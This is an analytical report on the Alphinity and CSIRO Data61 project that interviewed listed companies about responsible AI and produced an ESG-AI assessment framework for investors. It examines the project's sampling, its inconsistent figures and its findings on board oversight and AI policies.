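# The Alphinity and CSIRO Data61 research on responsible AI for investors

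## How the partnership began and who took part

In February 2023 the Sydney fund manager Alphinity Investment Management and Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, began a joint project on how investors can judge whether listed companies use artificial intelligence responsibly. The two teams interviewed 28 companies and used public documents to study 25 more. In April 2024 they published their findings and a free three-step assessment tool, the ESG-AI framework, in a jointly written CSIRO report, *The intersection of Responsible AI and ESG*.

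### The two organisations

Alphinity invests only in shares, and its managers pick them individually instead of tracking an index. Its founding partners had run Australian funds together since the early 2000s before they set up the firm in 2010. In 2015 they added a team for shares outside Australia, and the staff still own most of the business, according to Alphinity's company profile. Altiorem's *Alphinity 2024 ESG and sustainability report*, a library entry on the firm's annual review, lists A$42.6 billion in assets, five investment strategies and 21 employees. Fidante, a company in the Challenger financial group, supports Alphinity.

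CSIRO, the Commonwealth Scientific and Industrial Research Organisation, is a public body whose work ranges from food security to clean energy. Data61 had long worked on AI ethics before the project. It developed Australia's AI ethics framework in 2019, and by June 2023 it was focusing on putting the framework's principles into practice, according to InnovationAus' *CSIRO, fund manager partner on responsible AI framework*. That work produced a question bank for assessing AI risk and a catalogue of metrics, and the project drew on both.

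### ESG, responsible AI and the eight principles

ESG stands for environmental, social and governance, the non-financial matters on which investors assess companies. *Integrating ESG and AI* (Lee, Perera and colleagues, 2024), an academic paper from the project, gives carbon emissions and water use as environmental examples, staff diversity and working conditions as social ones, and board composition and audit practice as governance ones.

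No analyst can look into all of this for every company, so much of an analyst's work is deciding which issues are material, meaning important enough to affect an investment decision. Emissions are material for a steelmaker but much less so for a payroll software company. When public documents don't provide enough information, investors turn to engagement, which means meeting with a company to question it and ask it to change its practices or disclosure. Alphinity's *2024 ESG and Sustainability Report* counts nearly 200 such meetings with more than 120 companies that year, and 37% of the meetings led to a follow-up action.

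Alphinity first tried to judge the materiality of AI in a scoping note of May 2023, *The implications of AI across sectors and against 6 key ESG considerations* (2023). The note uses a three-level scale to rate six considerations for each sector: trust and security, data privacy, bias and inclusion, human capital, sentience, and the environment. (Its closing summary counts seven because it lists cyber security separately.) Alphinity's analysts judged privacy and cyber risks to be universal. They thought that loss of public trust and biased outcomes mattered most for businesses that deal directly with customers, such as banks and health care providers. They also flagged sentience, the possibility that AI might come to think and feel, as material for every sector, but it is not among the 12 ESG topics in the project's final report.

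Responsible AI, in the project's definition, means developing and using AI so that it benefits people and society while keeping the risk of harm low. The wording goes back to a 2023 book by two of the CSIRO researchers, Qinghua Lu and Liming Zhu, with two co-authors. On its own it would not get an investor very far, since almost any company could claim to meet it. So the project also defined responsible AI by the eight voluntary AI Ethics Principles that the Australian Government endorsed in November 2019. In brief, from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia’s AI Ethics Principles* (2019), they are:

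1. Human, societal and environmental wellbeing: AI systems should do good to individuals, society and the environment.
2. Human-centred values: they should respect human rights, diversity and people's autonomy.
3. Fairness: they should be accessible and inclusive, and should not discriminate unfairly.
4. Privacy protection and security: they should uphold privacy rights and keep data secure.
5. Reliability and safety: they should work as their makers intended.
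6. Transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when AI significantly affects them, and when they are dealing with an AI system.
7. Contestability: people should have a timely way to challenge a system that significantly affects them.
8. Accountability: identifiable people should answer for each phase of a system's life, and humans should be able to oversee it.

On 21 October 2025 the government published new guidance that replaced these principles as its main advice to industry. The guidance is built on six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and keep human control. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources now writes about the eight principles in the past tense and says the new guidance "evolves" them.

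The break is smaller than that suggests, because the National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI adoption* (2025), the full version of the new document, presents the six practices as consistent with the principles. Lee Hickin, the centre's executive director, makes the same point in a video that accompanies the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025). Data61 staff also worked on the new guidance, according to CSIRO's *Collaboration with the National AI Centre (NAIC)*. The government has therefore reorganised the headings that investors find in the 2024 tool, but it has not disowned the content under them.

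### The gap that both sides named

CSIRO and Alphinity wrote in their report that existing ESG frameworks had no measures for responsible AI. Some covered related subjects such as data privacy, but investors who wanted to analyse AI itself had nothing specific to work from. In *Achieving Responsible AI through ESG*, the project's second academic paper, Perera, Lee and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about the established reporting standards of the Global Reporting Initiative and the Sustainability Accounting Standards Board. Mary Manning, a portfolio manager at Alphinity, said that the United Nations Sustainable Development Goals, around which Alphinity builds its two sustainable funds, also leave out AI. She concluded that fund managers had to build their own frameworks, Dew (2023) reported in *AI presents greater threat than climate change*.

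The ethics principles had the opposite weakness. They were about AI, but each describes what "should" happen and none includes a numerical measure. An analyst can ask a bank whether its credit model is fair, but the principle doesn't help the analyst judge the answer or compare the bank with its rival. Companies seldom published figures that might have helped. When the report came out, Brookes noted in *Investor framework bridges AI ethics and ESG* that the principles had existed since 2019, yet there was still little guidance meant for investors.

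On the day of the launch, Keck (2024), writing for CSIRO, stated that investors had until then had no specific guidance on AI-related ESG risks. The project's own literature review does not fully support this. Lee and colleagues compare their framework with four earlier ones and class two of the four as aimed at investors, including a playbook published through the World Economic Forum in 2024. They credit all four with full coverage of the ESG topics, but found gaps in coverage of the eight principles and, above all, no toolkit that investors could readily use. Both the list of ESG topics and the set of principles came from their own project. Their comparison supports the narrower claim that nobody had yet given investors a working tool. Siljic (2024), in *Alphinity and CSIRO launch responsible AI toolkit*, mentioned that the Responsible Investment Association Australasia released an AI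 toolkit for financial advisers in the same week.

### What each side wanted

Alphinity was interested in AI ethics before the project began. Its distributor, Fidante, wrote in *What AI and Big Tech mean for responsible investors*, a podcast notice published by Livewire Markets, that the firm had included AI in its ESG process "for a number of years". Fidante was describing its own client, but Manning's *Is Google’s LaMDA chatbot sentient?* gives the claim some support. In it, Manning treated the ethics of AI development as an investment risk and proposed asking companies whether staff targets discourage employees from reporting problems with AI projects. In April 2023 Manning said on a podcast that getting AI wrong could threaten humanity more than climate change does.

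Alphinity's more everyday reason for the project was to get better information for choosing shares. When the partners announced it, Jessica Cairns, who leads Alphinity's ESG work, expected AI to improve company performance but foresaw risks in governance, operations and social licence (the public's willingness to let a company operate), and thought investors would increasingly have to spot them, according to CSIRO (2023). Cairns also hoped the work would become a foundation for modelling responsible AI within Alphinity's wider ESG analysis.

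CSIRO's reasons had more to do with Australia's interests. Liming Zhu, the research director in charge of its Responsible AI Initiative, said in the same announcement that the collaboration aimed to help Australian businesses attract global investment. He argued that Australia could lead the world in responsible AI, but only if people with different skills worked together to build measurements and tools. CSIRO's *Introducing an ESG-AI investor framework* (2023), an interim brochure, says that for Australia to adopt AI safely, companies must take up responsible practices and investors must understand what is at stake. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have the greatest leverage over companies on responsible AI. The scientists saw investors partly as a means of reaching companies, which is why the project's stated goals included pressing for standardised disclosure as well as helping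 fund managers with their analysis.

### From first talks to publication

CSIRO and Alphinity's first conversations, early in 2022, were about sustainable technology in general. In the report's foreword, they recall that these conversations led to the idea of joining ESG to the AI Ethics Principles. This was months before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so the idea predates the chatbot boom that both partners later used to explain why the work was urgent.

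The two teams agreed early in 2023 to develop a framework together, and the project started in February. The trade magazine Money Management mentioned the partnership on 12 April 2023, in Dew's article on Manning's warning, and Alphinity's scoping note named CSIRO as a partner in May. A press release formally announced the partnership on 5 June 2023, about four months after the project started.

Lee and colleagues divide the work into three phases. The team prepared its questions and chose its target companies from February to April 2023, met the companies from April to September, and built the framework from September 2023 to March 2024. In April 2023 Alphinity hoped for a joint report around September or October. By December CSIRO had promised it for March 2024, and the partners released it on 29 April 2024. They call the project a 12-month one, though February 2023 to March 2024 is 14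 months.

The partnership started in 2023, although the report, the tool and both academic papers were published in 2024. The end date is April 2024. CSIRO's launch article is dated 29 April, and Lee and colleagues also give April. Alphinity (2025), a note looking back on a year of using the framework, gives May instead, perhaps because the trade press covered the story in the first week of that month.

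### The people

The report lists a project team of eight, and the two papers share a different list of eight authors. Five people appear on both lists, which name eleven people in total, so no single document names everyone.

| Person | Post | Report's project team | Author of both papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jessica Cairns | Head of ESG and Sustainability, Alphinity | Yes | Yes |
| Moana Nottage | ESG and Sustainability Analyst, Alphinity | Yes | Yes |
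| Mary Manning | Portfolio Manager, Alphinity | Yes | No |
| Qinghua Lu | Responsible AI Science Team Leader, Data61 | Yes | Yes |
| Sung Une (Sunny) Lee | AI Governance and Architecture Lead, Data61 | Yes | Yes |
| Harsha Perera | Postdoctoral Researcher, Data61 | Yes | Yes |
| Sarah Kaur | Senior Design Thinking Practitioner, Data61 | Yes | No |
| Judy Slatyer | Lead, Responsible AI@Scale Think Tank, National AI Centre | Yes | No |
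| Liming Zhu | Research Director, CSIRO | No | Yes |
| Yue Liu | Data61 | No | Yes |
| Boming Xia | Data61 | No | Yes |

The only account of what each person contributed is from Lee and colleagues, who describe the team by role, not by name. They list three AI researchers, three ESG experts or investors, a design thinker, a senior industrial expert and a project manager. That is one person more than the report's team, and neither document names the project manager. The other eight roles fit the report's list. The AI researchers, probably Lu, Lee and Perera, supplied the knowledge of responsible AI and led the building of the framework. The investors, probably Cairns, Nottage and Manning, explained how fund managers work, wrote the ESG questions for the interviews and tried out successive drafts of the tool in their own workflow. This gave the researchers a real user to test the tool on from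 the start, but that user was a single firm that was also helping to design it.

Kaur, the design thinker, was responsible for usability. Slatyer is the most likely match for the senior industrial expert, who helped choose sectors and companies and balanced the views of researchers and investors. Slatyer's think tank advises on how industry can adopt AI responsibly at scale. It belonged to the National AI Centre, which was then part of CSIRO and is now part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources.

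Zhu is not on the report's team list but spoke for CSIRO at both the announcement and the launch. Liu and Xia appear only in the papers' bylines, and neither paper describes what they did, but their earlier publications suggest their role. Both helped write the question bank, published in July 2023 while the interviews were under way, and Xia was lead author on the metrics catalogue. The most detailed part of the finished tool is based on those two works.

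## How the companies were chosen and interviewed

Planning ran from February to April 2023. According to Perera and colleagues, the team began with a hybrid workshop, where it set the research goals and decided which sectors and companies to approach. Before the interviews, it read each company's website, annual reports and press coverage, and used them to draft a questionnaire on ESG and AI.

The team invited companies through its own networks, so they aren't a random sample of listed companies. In the press release of 5 June 2023, which CSIRO (2023) republished, Jessica Cairns of Alphinity also invited companies that were "more advanced in their adoption of AI", or were actively exploring it, to take part. Interviews had already started by then, so not every company joined through this public call.

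### The sample

Twenty-eight listed companies from eight sectors agreed to an interview. Seventeen are Australian and the other 11 come from Europe, Asia and America. Perera and colleagues list all 28 with a short description in place of a name. (They number two companies 28 and none 26, but the list does have 28 rows.) Sorted by sector, it looks like this:

| Sector | Australian | Overseas | Total |
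|---|---|---|---|
| Financials | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Information technology | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Communication services | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Consumer discretionary (non-essential goods and services) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Energy | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Industrials | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Materials | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Real estate | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 17 | 11 | 28 |

All seven financial companies are Australian, while five of the six technology companies are from overseas. Any comparison of Australian with global companies is therefore partly a comparison of financial companies with technology companies, which would probably be ahead on AI wherever they were based. The list has no health care company, although Alphinity had identified that sector as especially exposed in its scoping note.

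The desktop review used public documents to study 25 more companies, which partly offset the sample's tilt towards Australia. According to CSIRO's April 2024 report, 19 of them were global and 6 were Australian. That brings the total to 53 companies, 30 of them from outside Australia. The report's summary of its methods doesn't explain how the team chose the 25. A desktop review can show whether a company has published an AI policy, but not whether it has an unpublished one, and one of the project's main aims was to measure the gap between the policies companies have and those they publish.

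### The interviews

The interviews took place from April to September 2023. Each lasted an hour and involved two to five people from the company. CSIRO's interim brochure, *Assessing Responsible AI through an ESG lens* (December 2023), describes the interviewees as digital and technology experts. At Microsoft, the team interviewed Lee Hickin, then the company's AI policy and technology lead and now head of the National AI Centre.

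Perera and colleagues published four of the interview questions. Interviewers asked how the company was integrating AI into its business, what the main applications were and how they might develop over five years. They asked whether the company had a responsible AI policy or framework, whether this was internal or external, and how it fitted into the company's governance. They also asked about AI expertise on the board and among executives and, if there was none, whether training was a focus. The fourth question was "What metrics does the company use to measure responsible AI, including progress?"

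Alphinity's *ESG and Sustainability Report* for the 18 months to December 2023 includes another interview question. The interviewers asked what makes an AI application "high-risk" or "sensitive" enough for a company to give it extra checks or refer it to senior management. This is a good question for investors because, to answer it well, a company has to describe a threshold and name who acts when a project crosses it, rather than repeat its principles.

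The companies ranged from one of the world's largest software makers to a luxury carmaker that hardly used AI, so the team tailored the questionnaire to each one. This made better use of each hour-long interview, but the companies didn't all answer the same questions. A percentage "of interviewed companies" may therefore rest on fewer than 28 clear answers. Even if all 28 gave one, each company would account for 3.6 percentage points.

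To protect sensitive information, the team took detailed notes instead of recording the interviews, then typed the notes up and stored them securely. People probably speak more freely when they aren't being recorded, but the notes are the only evidence of what they said, so nobody can check their exact words.

### From notes to findings

The AI researchers and the investors first analysed the results separately. They then met to discuss points that were unclear or on which they had reached different conclusions, and in several workshops the whole team picked out the most important insights and worked on recommendations for companies. Starting separately was a sensible precaution, because an investor might take a confident account of an AI strategy as a sign of good management, while a researcher would notice that nobody had mentioned testing. But both groups depended on the same notes, so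 neither could see what the note-takers had missed. Perera and colleagues also don't report how often the groups disagreed or how they settled their disagreements.

Both groups sorted the material under four headings: board oversight, commitment to responsible AI, implementation, and metrics. These are also the four categories of governance indicators in the ESG-AI framework, which the project built partly from the interviews. The overlap makes the findings easy to use with the framework, but they can't serve as independent evidence that its categories are right, because the team looked for evidence under those headings.

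The team began building the tool in September 2023, combining the interview results with expert opinion, CSIRO's earlier question bank and metrics catalogue, and grey literature (reports and guidance published outside academic journals). A core group met weekly for nearly five months, according to Lee and colleagues. The team produced the framework itself, a set of spreadsheet templates and the final version of the company insights.

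In the December brochure, CSIRO said it planned to choose one or two sectors, contact companies and assess them before the final report. The April 2024 report's outline of the last phase lists confirming the framework, developing templates and finalising the insights, but not the company assessments, so it is unclear whether they took place.

### Where the numbers disagree

The December brochure and the web page that introduced it, Alphinity's *Assessing Responsible AI through an ESG lens*, give the number of interviews as 30. The April 2024 report and *One Year On*, Alphinity's later look back at the project, give the number of companies as 28. CSIRO gave it as "more than 28" in the launch release.

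The brochure's own percentages favour the lower figure. It puts financial companies at 25% of the sample and real estate at 3.6%, which are seven companies and one company out of 28. No whole number out of 30 gives either percentage. (The brochure's regional shares, oddly, fit a total of 27.)

The higher figure may include conversations that the team later left out of the sample. Alphinity's log of its ESG meetings gives this some support. It labels meetings with 18 Australian companies "AI research project", one more than the 17 in the sample. All but one of the 18 fit the descriptions of Australian companies that Perera and colleagues give. The exception is Aristocrat Leisure, a maker of gambling machines, which Alphinity met in February 2023, while the team was still planning. That meeting could have been a trial run, but this is only an inference and would explain just one of the two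 extra interviews.

The log also lists meetings with Technology One and Macquarie Group in October 2023. Both companies fit descriptions in the sample, so the interviews probably ran a few weeks past the September end date that Lee and colleagues give.

The discrepancy over invitations is much larger. According to both CSIRO's report and Lee and colleagues, 34% of the invited companies declined. If all the others accepted, the 28 participants were 66% of the total, and the team invited about 42 companies. But Perera and colleagues write that the team invited over 100 companies and that 28 accepted. These accounts can both be true if many companies never replied. Out of 100 invitations, 34 refusals and 28 acceptances would leave 38 without an answer. None of the project's documents gives this breakdown, so it too is an inference. The difference affects how much can be concluded from the sample,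 because about two in three invited companies agreed to talk about their AI if there were 42 invitations, but fewer than three in ten did if there were over 100.

The two papers also differ on who ran the interviews, though the same eight people wrote both. Lee and colleagues say one investor and one AI researcher asked the questions. Perera and colleagues say two investors conducted the interviews, with one to three researchers joining "most of the time". Perhaps two investors usually attended and one of them shared the questioning with a researcher. If some interviews had no researcher present, as Perera and colleagues' wording implies, those companies may have faced fewer technical follow-up questions.

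### Who agreed to talk, and to whom

The selection probably favoured companies that were comfortable discussing AI. The public call asked for companies already using or exploring it, and those that declined often said their responsible AI work was immature. Many felt they didn't yet have enough to share, according to the December brochure. The sample therefore probably makes large listed companies look further along in 2023 than they were.

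There are two reasons to be cautious about this. Some companies declined because of market sensitivity, meaning they worried that what they told an investor could affect their share price, and these companies may have had ambitious AI plans. The sample also includes several companies that made little use of AI. Besides the carmaker, Perera and colleagues list a stock exchange that relied mainly on its staff and an oil and gas producer in the early stages of digitisation.

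A more awkward problem is that the interviewers might buy or sell the company's shares, which gives its executives a reason to make its AI look both profitable and under control. Many of the companies also knew Alphinity well. Of the 18 Australian companies in the log, 11 had at least one other ESG meeting with the firm in the same 18 months, on subjects such as climate change and executive pay. Another of the 18 was Challenger, so Alphinity was in effect assessing the parent of its distributor, Fidante.

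The published examples are skewed in the same way. The team obtained consent for every quotation and case study in the report, and the companies named in its insights appear mostly as models of good practice. The blunter verdicts, such as "limited AI expertise; unclear strategy", are in the later paper, next to descriptions of unnamed companies.

Still, the researchers probably couldn't have got these meetings without an investor. Companies are used to explaining themselves to people who may buy their shares. Before Alphinity invested in Motorola Solutions, which sells AI-assisted video surveillance, it asked to discuss data privacy and facial recognition. In two meetings, it spoke to the vice-presidents for ethics and for legal affairs and to the chair of the technology advisory committee. Such access can add detail even when a company already publishes a great deal. Microsoft, for example,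 described to Alphinity how its responsible AI office, a council and 150 "champions" around the business connect the board and executives with engineers. An investor also knows which answers would change an investment decision, which helps when there is only an hour.

Perera and colleagues acknowledge two limits. About 60% of the companies are Australian, so the findings may not hold in other regions, and they hope to include more countries in future work. They also relied on what interviewees told them and didn't check it against what the companies did. The background reading before each interview doesn't provide that check, because companies also write their own annual reports and websites. The evidence that a company had an internal AI policy, for example, is usually that someone from the company said so to a possible shareholder.

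## What the interviews found about companies' use and governance of AI

### How far companies had got with AI

Most of the companies had plans for AI in 2023, and a few had used it for decades. CSIRO found that 62% of those interviewed, or about 17 of the 28, had started an AI strategy or already put one in place. The interview counts here are approximate because CSIRO didn't publish the number of companies behind its percentages. None of the four main interview figures matches a whole number of companies out of 28, though 16 out of 26 would round to 62%.

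The overseas companies, which included most of the technology companies, were generally ahead. Shell, for example, was already planning for different scenarios in the 1970s and 1980s and testing products with statistical methods that would now count as machine learning. Around 2013 it began to build AI into its operations. By the time of the interview it had connected almost all its assets to one data platform and had hundreds of uses for AI, such as spotting patterns that come before a pump fails. Its internal AI community, which it set up in 2013 to raise awareness, had more than 11,000 members.

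MercadoLibre, the largest e-commerce and financial technology company in Latin America, used machine learning to increase sales, detect fraud, run its logistics and analyse credit. It kept a human in the loop to limit the risks and acknowledged, more openly than most companies in the published examples, that this could slow the development and release of new tools.

Among the Australian companies, the banks had made the most progress with AI. Commonwealth Bank bought a minority stake in the Californian machine-learning company H2O.ai in 2021, and the two now build AI tools together. Westpac reported a 46% productivity improvement in a test of generative AI tools, though CSIRO gives no details of the test. Many other Australian companies were only beginning to consider how they might use AI. Perera and colleagues, however, use the banks as an example of Australian companies that lagged behind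 global ones. The banks could have been ahead of other Australian companies but still behind global companies such as Shell.

This selection from the one-line interview summaries by Perera and colleagues shows how far apart the companies were:

| Company | Strengths noted | Gaps noted |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting and technology company (overseas) | Strong AI expertise, public policy, clear implementation | None |
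| Oil and gas multinational (overseas) | Advanced principles, large AI team, focus on assurance | None |
| Large bank (Australian) | Directors with technology expertise, internal framework | Next strategic steps less clear |
| Iron ore miner (Australian) | Strong digital strategy, ESG awareness | No specific management of AI risk |
| Investment holding company (overseas) | Strong awareness of responsible AI | Limited expertise, unclear strategy, high exposure to risk |
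| Communications provider (overseas) | Support from the chief executive, early risk assessment | No formal strategy, guardrails still in development |
| Luxury carmaker (overseas) | Exploring modest productivity gains | Hardly any use of AI |

In nine of the 28 lines, about a third, the AI strategy is missing, unclear or unfinished. A petroleum producer, a toll-road operator and the communications provider in the table had no specific or formal strategy. One of the nine lines, on an Australian software company, could also mean that the company did have a strategy. The one-third share fits the 62% figure reasonably well. The lines are short judgements, not scores on a common scale, so they can't be used to rank the companies.

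### Board oversight

About 12 of the companies (42%) passed CSIRO's test of board capability. A company could pass by having one director with strong technology or AI skills, two directors with some, or evidence that it was improving awareness and skills through training.

The third way makes the figure hard to use, because it counts a board still learning the basics the same as one with a former software executive. The number of boards that could challenge management on AI was probably well below 12. The other 16 or so companies didn't meet even this fairly generous test.

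ANZ, another large Australian bank, had noticed the gap some years earlier and appointed directors with the right experience. MercadoLibre already had strong AI expertise on its board. But companies compete for the few people with this expertise, so training existing directors is more realistic for most companies. CSIRO found that companies had not yet fully explored such training.

Many companies reported to their boards on AI, but only ad hoc, whereas climate change or health and safety can be a standing agenda item. These reports covered AI opportunities and uptake. If a board hears about AI mainly when managers have something new to propose, it may not learn that an existing system is going wrong.

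### Policies, and two figures that conflict

According to CSIRO's April 2024 report, 40% of interviewed companies had an internal responsible AI policy, "yet only 10% shared these publicly". Perera and colleagues make clear that the 10% refers to all the companies interviewed, not just those with a policy. About 11 companies had a policy, and about three of them had published it.

Four months earlier, CSIRO had reported in its December 2023 brochure that 39% of interviewed companies had a *public* policy or framework, which would be 11 companies instead of three. Eight companies are unlikely to have withdrawn their policies in those four months, and the interviews had already finished by then.

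More likely, the team changed the label. Eleven out of 28 is 39%, close to 40%, so both figures may describe the same 11 or so companies. The team might first have called these companies' policies public and later realised that most were internal. This is an inference, since neither document mentions the change.

Other evidence favours the lower figure. About ten of the one-line summaries in Perera and colleagues mention existing responsible AI principles, policies or frameworks, and only two describe them as public. In 2025 Alphinity still called Commonwealth Bank one of the only Australian companies with a public position. If hardly any of the 17 Australian companies had published a policy, the 39% figure could be right only if nearly all 11 overseas companies had, including the carmaker that hardly used AI.

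CSIRO supported its 10% figure by citing the World Benchmarking Alliance, which ranks large companies on their contribution to the UN Sustainable Development Goals, but it misread the source. CSIRO wrote that only 19 of the 200 companies the alliance had evaluated (9.5%) had announced AI principles. In the alliance's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023), 52 of the 200 (26%) had public principles, and 19 is the number of companies whose first AI principles were published since September 2022.

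The corrected figure still means that nearly three-quarters of the companies had published nothing of the kind, but it doesn't show that 10% is typical. All 200 are technology companies, which have more reason than a miner or a property developer to explain their AI. Principles are also easier to publish than a full policy, and the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Plugging the AI transparency gap* (2025) calls them a "safe" disclosure.

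The count has risen since, to 71 companies in September 2024 and 77 in the 2025 assessment. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Closing the workforce blind spot in corporate AI governance* still used the figure of 77 in July 2026. Growth has slowed, with nine companies publishing principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 the year before, according to the Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*. Only 24 of the 200 companies explained how they govern AI internally.

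### Working controls

CSIRO repeatedly found companies that had a responsible AI framework but showed little evidence of using it. Similarly, the World Benchmarking Alliance found in 2023 that only eight of the 52 companies with public AI principles clearly showed how they put them into practice.

Microsoft was the main exception among the interviewed companies. It defines which uses of AI are sensitive and requires its Office of Responsible AI to review any system that meets the definition, so engineers can tell when to stop and whom to ask. Even so, Perera and colleagues noted that the company had "no specific reporting line". They did not name it, but it can be identified as Microsoft by its 150 responsible AI champions.

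Other companies added AI to controls they already had. Wesfarmers, an Australian group with retail and other businesses, brought together leaders from across the company to choose AI projects and decide on risks. The property company Mirvac assessed each proposed use of AI with a matrix of risks and rewards. Woodside Energy wrote its corporate values into its AI framework, because a technology could "tick the boxes" and still not suit the company's culture.

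CSIRO recommends this approach. One advantage is that staff already know how to use the existing systems. But a general risk process may miss problems specific to AI, and CSIRO accepted in the December brochure that some uses might need specialised governance.

Many companies that didn't develop AI themselves hadn't considered managing its risks through procurement. This is a serious gap, because a supplier's recruitment tool can discriminate against applicants as easily as one built in-house. ANZ, by contrast, aimed to develop high-risk customer applications itself. Its advice was to keep strategy, governance and risk in-house and "hold responsibility for the outcomes".

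The finding on procurement has better outside support than most. Starting in 2022, a separate group of investors working with the World Benchmarking Alliance approached a different set of companies, 44 in the technology sector, and found that neither buyers nor sellers of AI tools clearly explained what checks they carried out.

Some companies restricted their staff's use of tools such as ChatGPT, while others preferred to teach employees about them. CSIRO treats the restrictions as a sign of excessive caution that could hold back productivity, and Keck links them to weak governance. This criticism seems harsh for 2023, because a company that had not yet worked out how to protect confidential data had a good reason to restrict a new chatbot for a while.

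### What companies told investors

All 25 companies in the desktop review had announced a recent AI initiative, but only 13 (52%) highlighted AI as a key opportunity in recent annual reports. These figures are more reliable than those from the interviews because they come from public documents.

The other 12 companies may have been slow to report something important, or their initiatives may have been too small to belong in an annual report. Announcing a pilot project in a press release takes little effort and almost no commitment. The 52% also includes companies that called AI an opportunity, so it doesn't show how many discussed the risks.

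The interviews suggest that at least some companies were under-reporting their work on AI. CSIRO met companies that spoke enthusiastically about AI and were investing heavily in exploring it, but didn't mention it in their risk statements, strategic priorities or annual reports.

Public targets were rare. CSIRO singles out the consulting company Accenture, which had announced that it would invest US$3 billion in AI and double its AI workforce from 40,000 to 80,000. The money was for Accenture's data and AI practice as a whole, according to CSIRO's own case study, although CSIRO presents it as an investment in responsible AI. The targets measure that business's growth, and a company could meet both without making any of its systems safer.

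### What companies worried about, and what they left out

Data privacy and cyber security came up consistently as the ESG issues most material to AI. Many companies also worried about their reputation, consumer trust and regulation, and some were waiting for the European Union's AI Act and international standards before doing much. ANZ was concerned about criminals using AI for impersonation and scams.

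Some companies had tried out AI systems meant to keep workers safe, such as cameras and wearable sensors, and the researchers were surprised to find that employees objected to the surveillance. A sensor that warns of an accident can also intrude on workers' privacy by recording how long they rest.

None of the interviewees identified human rights or modern slavery as a concern, even though respect for human rights is part of one of the eight ethics principles. This may be partly because most of them were digital and technology specialists, who would naturally think of data and security first, and because none of the four published interview questions mentions human rights.

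In the World Benchmarking Alliance's 2023 count, 31 of the 52 technology companies with AI principles cited human rights. But in its 2025 assessment, none of the 200 companies showed proof of comprehensive human rights impact assessments for their AI.

The companies also insisted that AI would support workers, not replace them. Executives have good reasons to tell investors and staff this, whatever they expect to happen. Similarly, when the World Benchmarking Alliance examined public AI disclosures from its 200 technology companies, only Deutsche Telekom explicitly mentioned that AI might displace jobs.

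### Case studies that read better than the interview results

CSIRO's April 2024 report calls the approach of Transurban, an Australian toll-road company, "leading". It credits Transurban with a responsible AI assurance framework, dedicated reporting to the board and strong risk management. By contrast, Perera and colleagues write that "one of the world's largest toll-road operators" had experienced governance and recognised the need to manage bias, but had "no specific AI strategy" and unclear risk management.

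The match is a fairly safe inference, since Transurban took part and the list has only one toll-road operator. The missing strategy doesn't contradict the case study, because a company can check its AI systems carefully without an overall plan for them. The two accounts of risk management are harder to reconcile. Transurban may have improved between the interview and publication, or the researchers may have softened a text that needed the company's consent.

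Woodside seems to be a similar case. CSIRO praises it as a leader in digital technology with an AI framework dating from 2018 or 2019, but the line in the later paper that best fits Woodside describes a strong digital focus and "no AI strategy". The case studies are useful to investors as examples of particular practices, but not as assessments of whole companies.

### Whether a strong ESG record predicts responsible AI

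Because companies disclose so little about AI, CSIRO and Alphinity suggest that investors look at a company's general ESG record. They argue that a company that already thinks carefully about how it affects people, and how the public sees it, will probably approach AI with the same care. Such companies tend to have respected boards and good disclosure. AI also changes too quickly for companies to have a long record of managing it, so investors can look instead for good leadership on cyber security, diversity and employee engagement.

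Perera and colleagues write that strong ESG performance "correlates with increased confidence in managing AI", but the project offers very little evidence for this. They give no correlation coefficient, ESG scores or measure of confidence. They illustrate the point with two companies, Mirvac and the electronics company Keysight, which gave its staff a "safe sandbox" for trying out AI tools. The claim is still plausible, because managing ESG and managing AI clearly involve some of the same skills. A company that can't protect its customer data, for example, is unlikely to protect it better once it adds AI.

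To test the claim, researchers would have to compare companies' earlier ESG records with the later outcomes of their AI systems, such as incidents, complaints or discriminatory decisions, rather than measure confidence. The project collected no such data. Its interviewers also judged a company's ESG work and its AI in the same meetings, so a good impression of the ESG work could easily have influenced their view of the AI.

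The one-line summaries don't show a clear pattern either. Only four of them mention ESG, and two of those fit the claim. An investment manager with limited ESG awareness was at an early stage with responsible AI, and a steel producer with reasonable awareness had an internal framework. But the iron ore miner had ESG awareness and didn't specifically manage AI risk, and a property developer with a strong ESG focus had no AI expertise on its board.

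That developer is almost certainly Mirvac, since the sample included just one real estate company and Mirvac is the only one that can be identified. So one of the two companies chosen to show that a good ESG record carries over to AI lacked something basic to AI governance by the project's own standards. Keck, in CSIRO's launch article, calls relying on existing ESG frameworks a "handy stopgap", and the evidence supports little more than that. A good record may be a reason to expect sensible answers from a company, but investors still need to ask it about AI directly.

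## How the findings became a scoring tool, and its use since 2024

### From findings to indicators

Several indicators in the ESG-AI framework come from the interviews. Boards often received only ad hoc updates on AI, so the team wrote an indicator for board accountability. A company meets it if its board or a board committee has explicit responsibility for responsible AI and receives a structured report at least once a year. Few companies published their AI policies, so the team made having a public policy another indicator. Microsoft's rules on sensitive uses of AI helped inspire a third.

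Some findings changed when they became part of the tool. In the interviews, a board could pass the capability test through training alone, but the indicator requires at least one director with strong technology experience, so some boards that passed in 2023 would now fail. The indicator is also looser in one respect, since the director's experience doesn't have to include AI.

Lee and colleagues gave the gap in procurement less attention than it deserved. They put supplier risk among the detailed questions in the third step, but the governance indicators mention procurement only as one of several business processes. To address the lack of discussion of human rights, they built the third step around all eight ethics principles. One of its questions is whether a company covers AI in its human rights and modern slavery strategy.

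The investors on the team contributed governance indicators they already used in their ESG work. The third step is based on Data61's question bank and metrics catalogue. About 28 of its 42 questions draw on the European Union's AI Act, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or both. Other sources include impact assessments from Microsoft and the Canadian government. The third step therefore draws more on regulators and existing checklists than on the 28 interviews.

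### Step 1: which uses of AI are material

The first step is for screening many companies quickly. The team used investor reports and media coverage to pick three common uses of AI in each of nine sectors, 27 in all. It then rated how material each use was, with help from two investors. Health care is one of the nine sectors, although the team interviewed no health care company.

Three inputs determine the rating. The first is regulatory risk, measured on a scale adapted from the EU's AI Act, with an extra level for uses that nobody has yet classified. CSIRO gives credit scoring as an example of high risk, because it affects people's access to an essential service.

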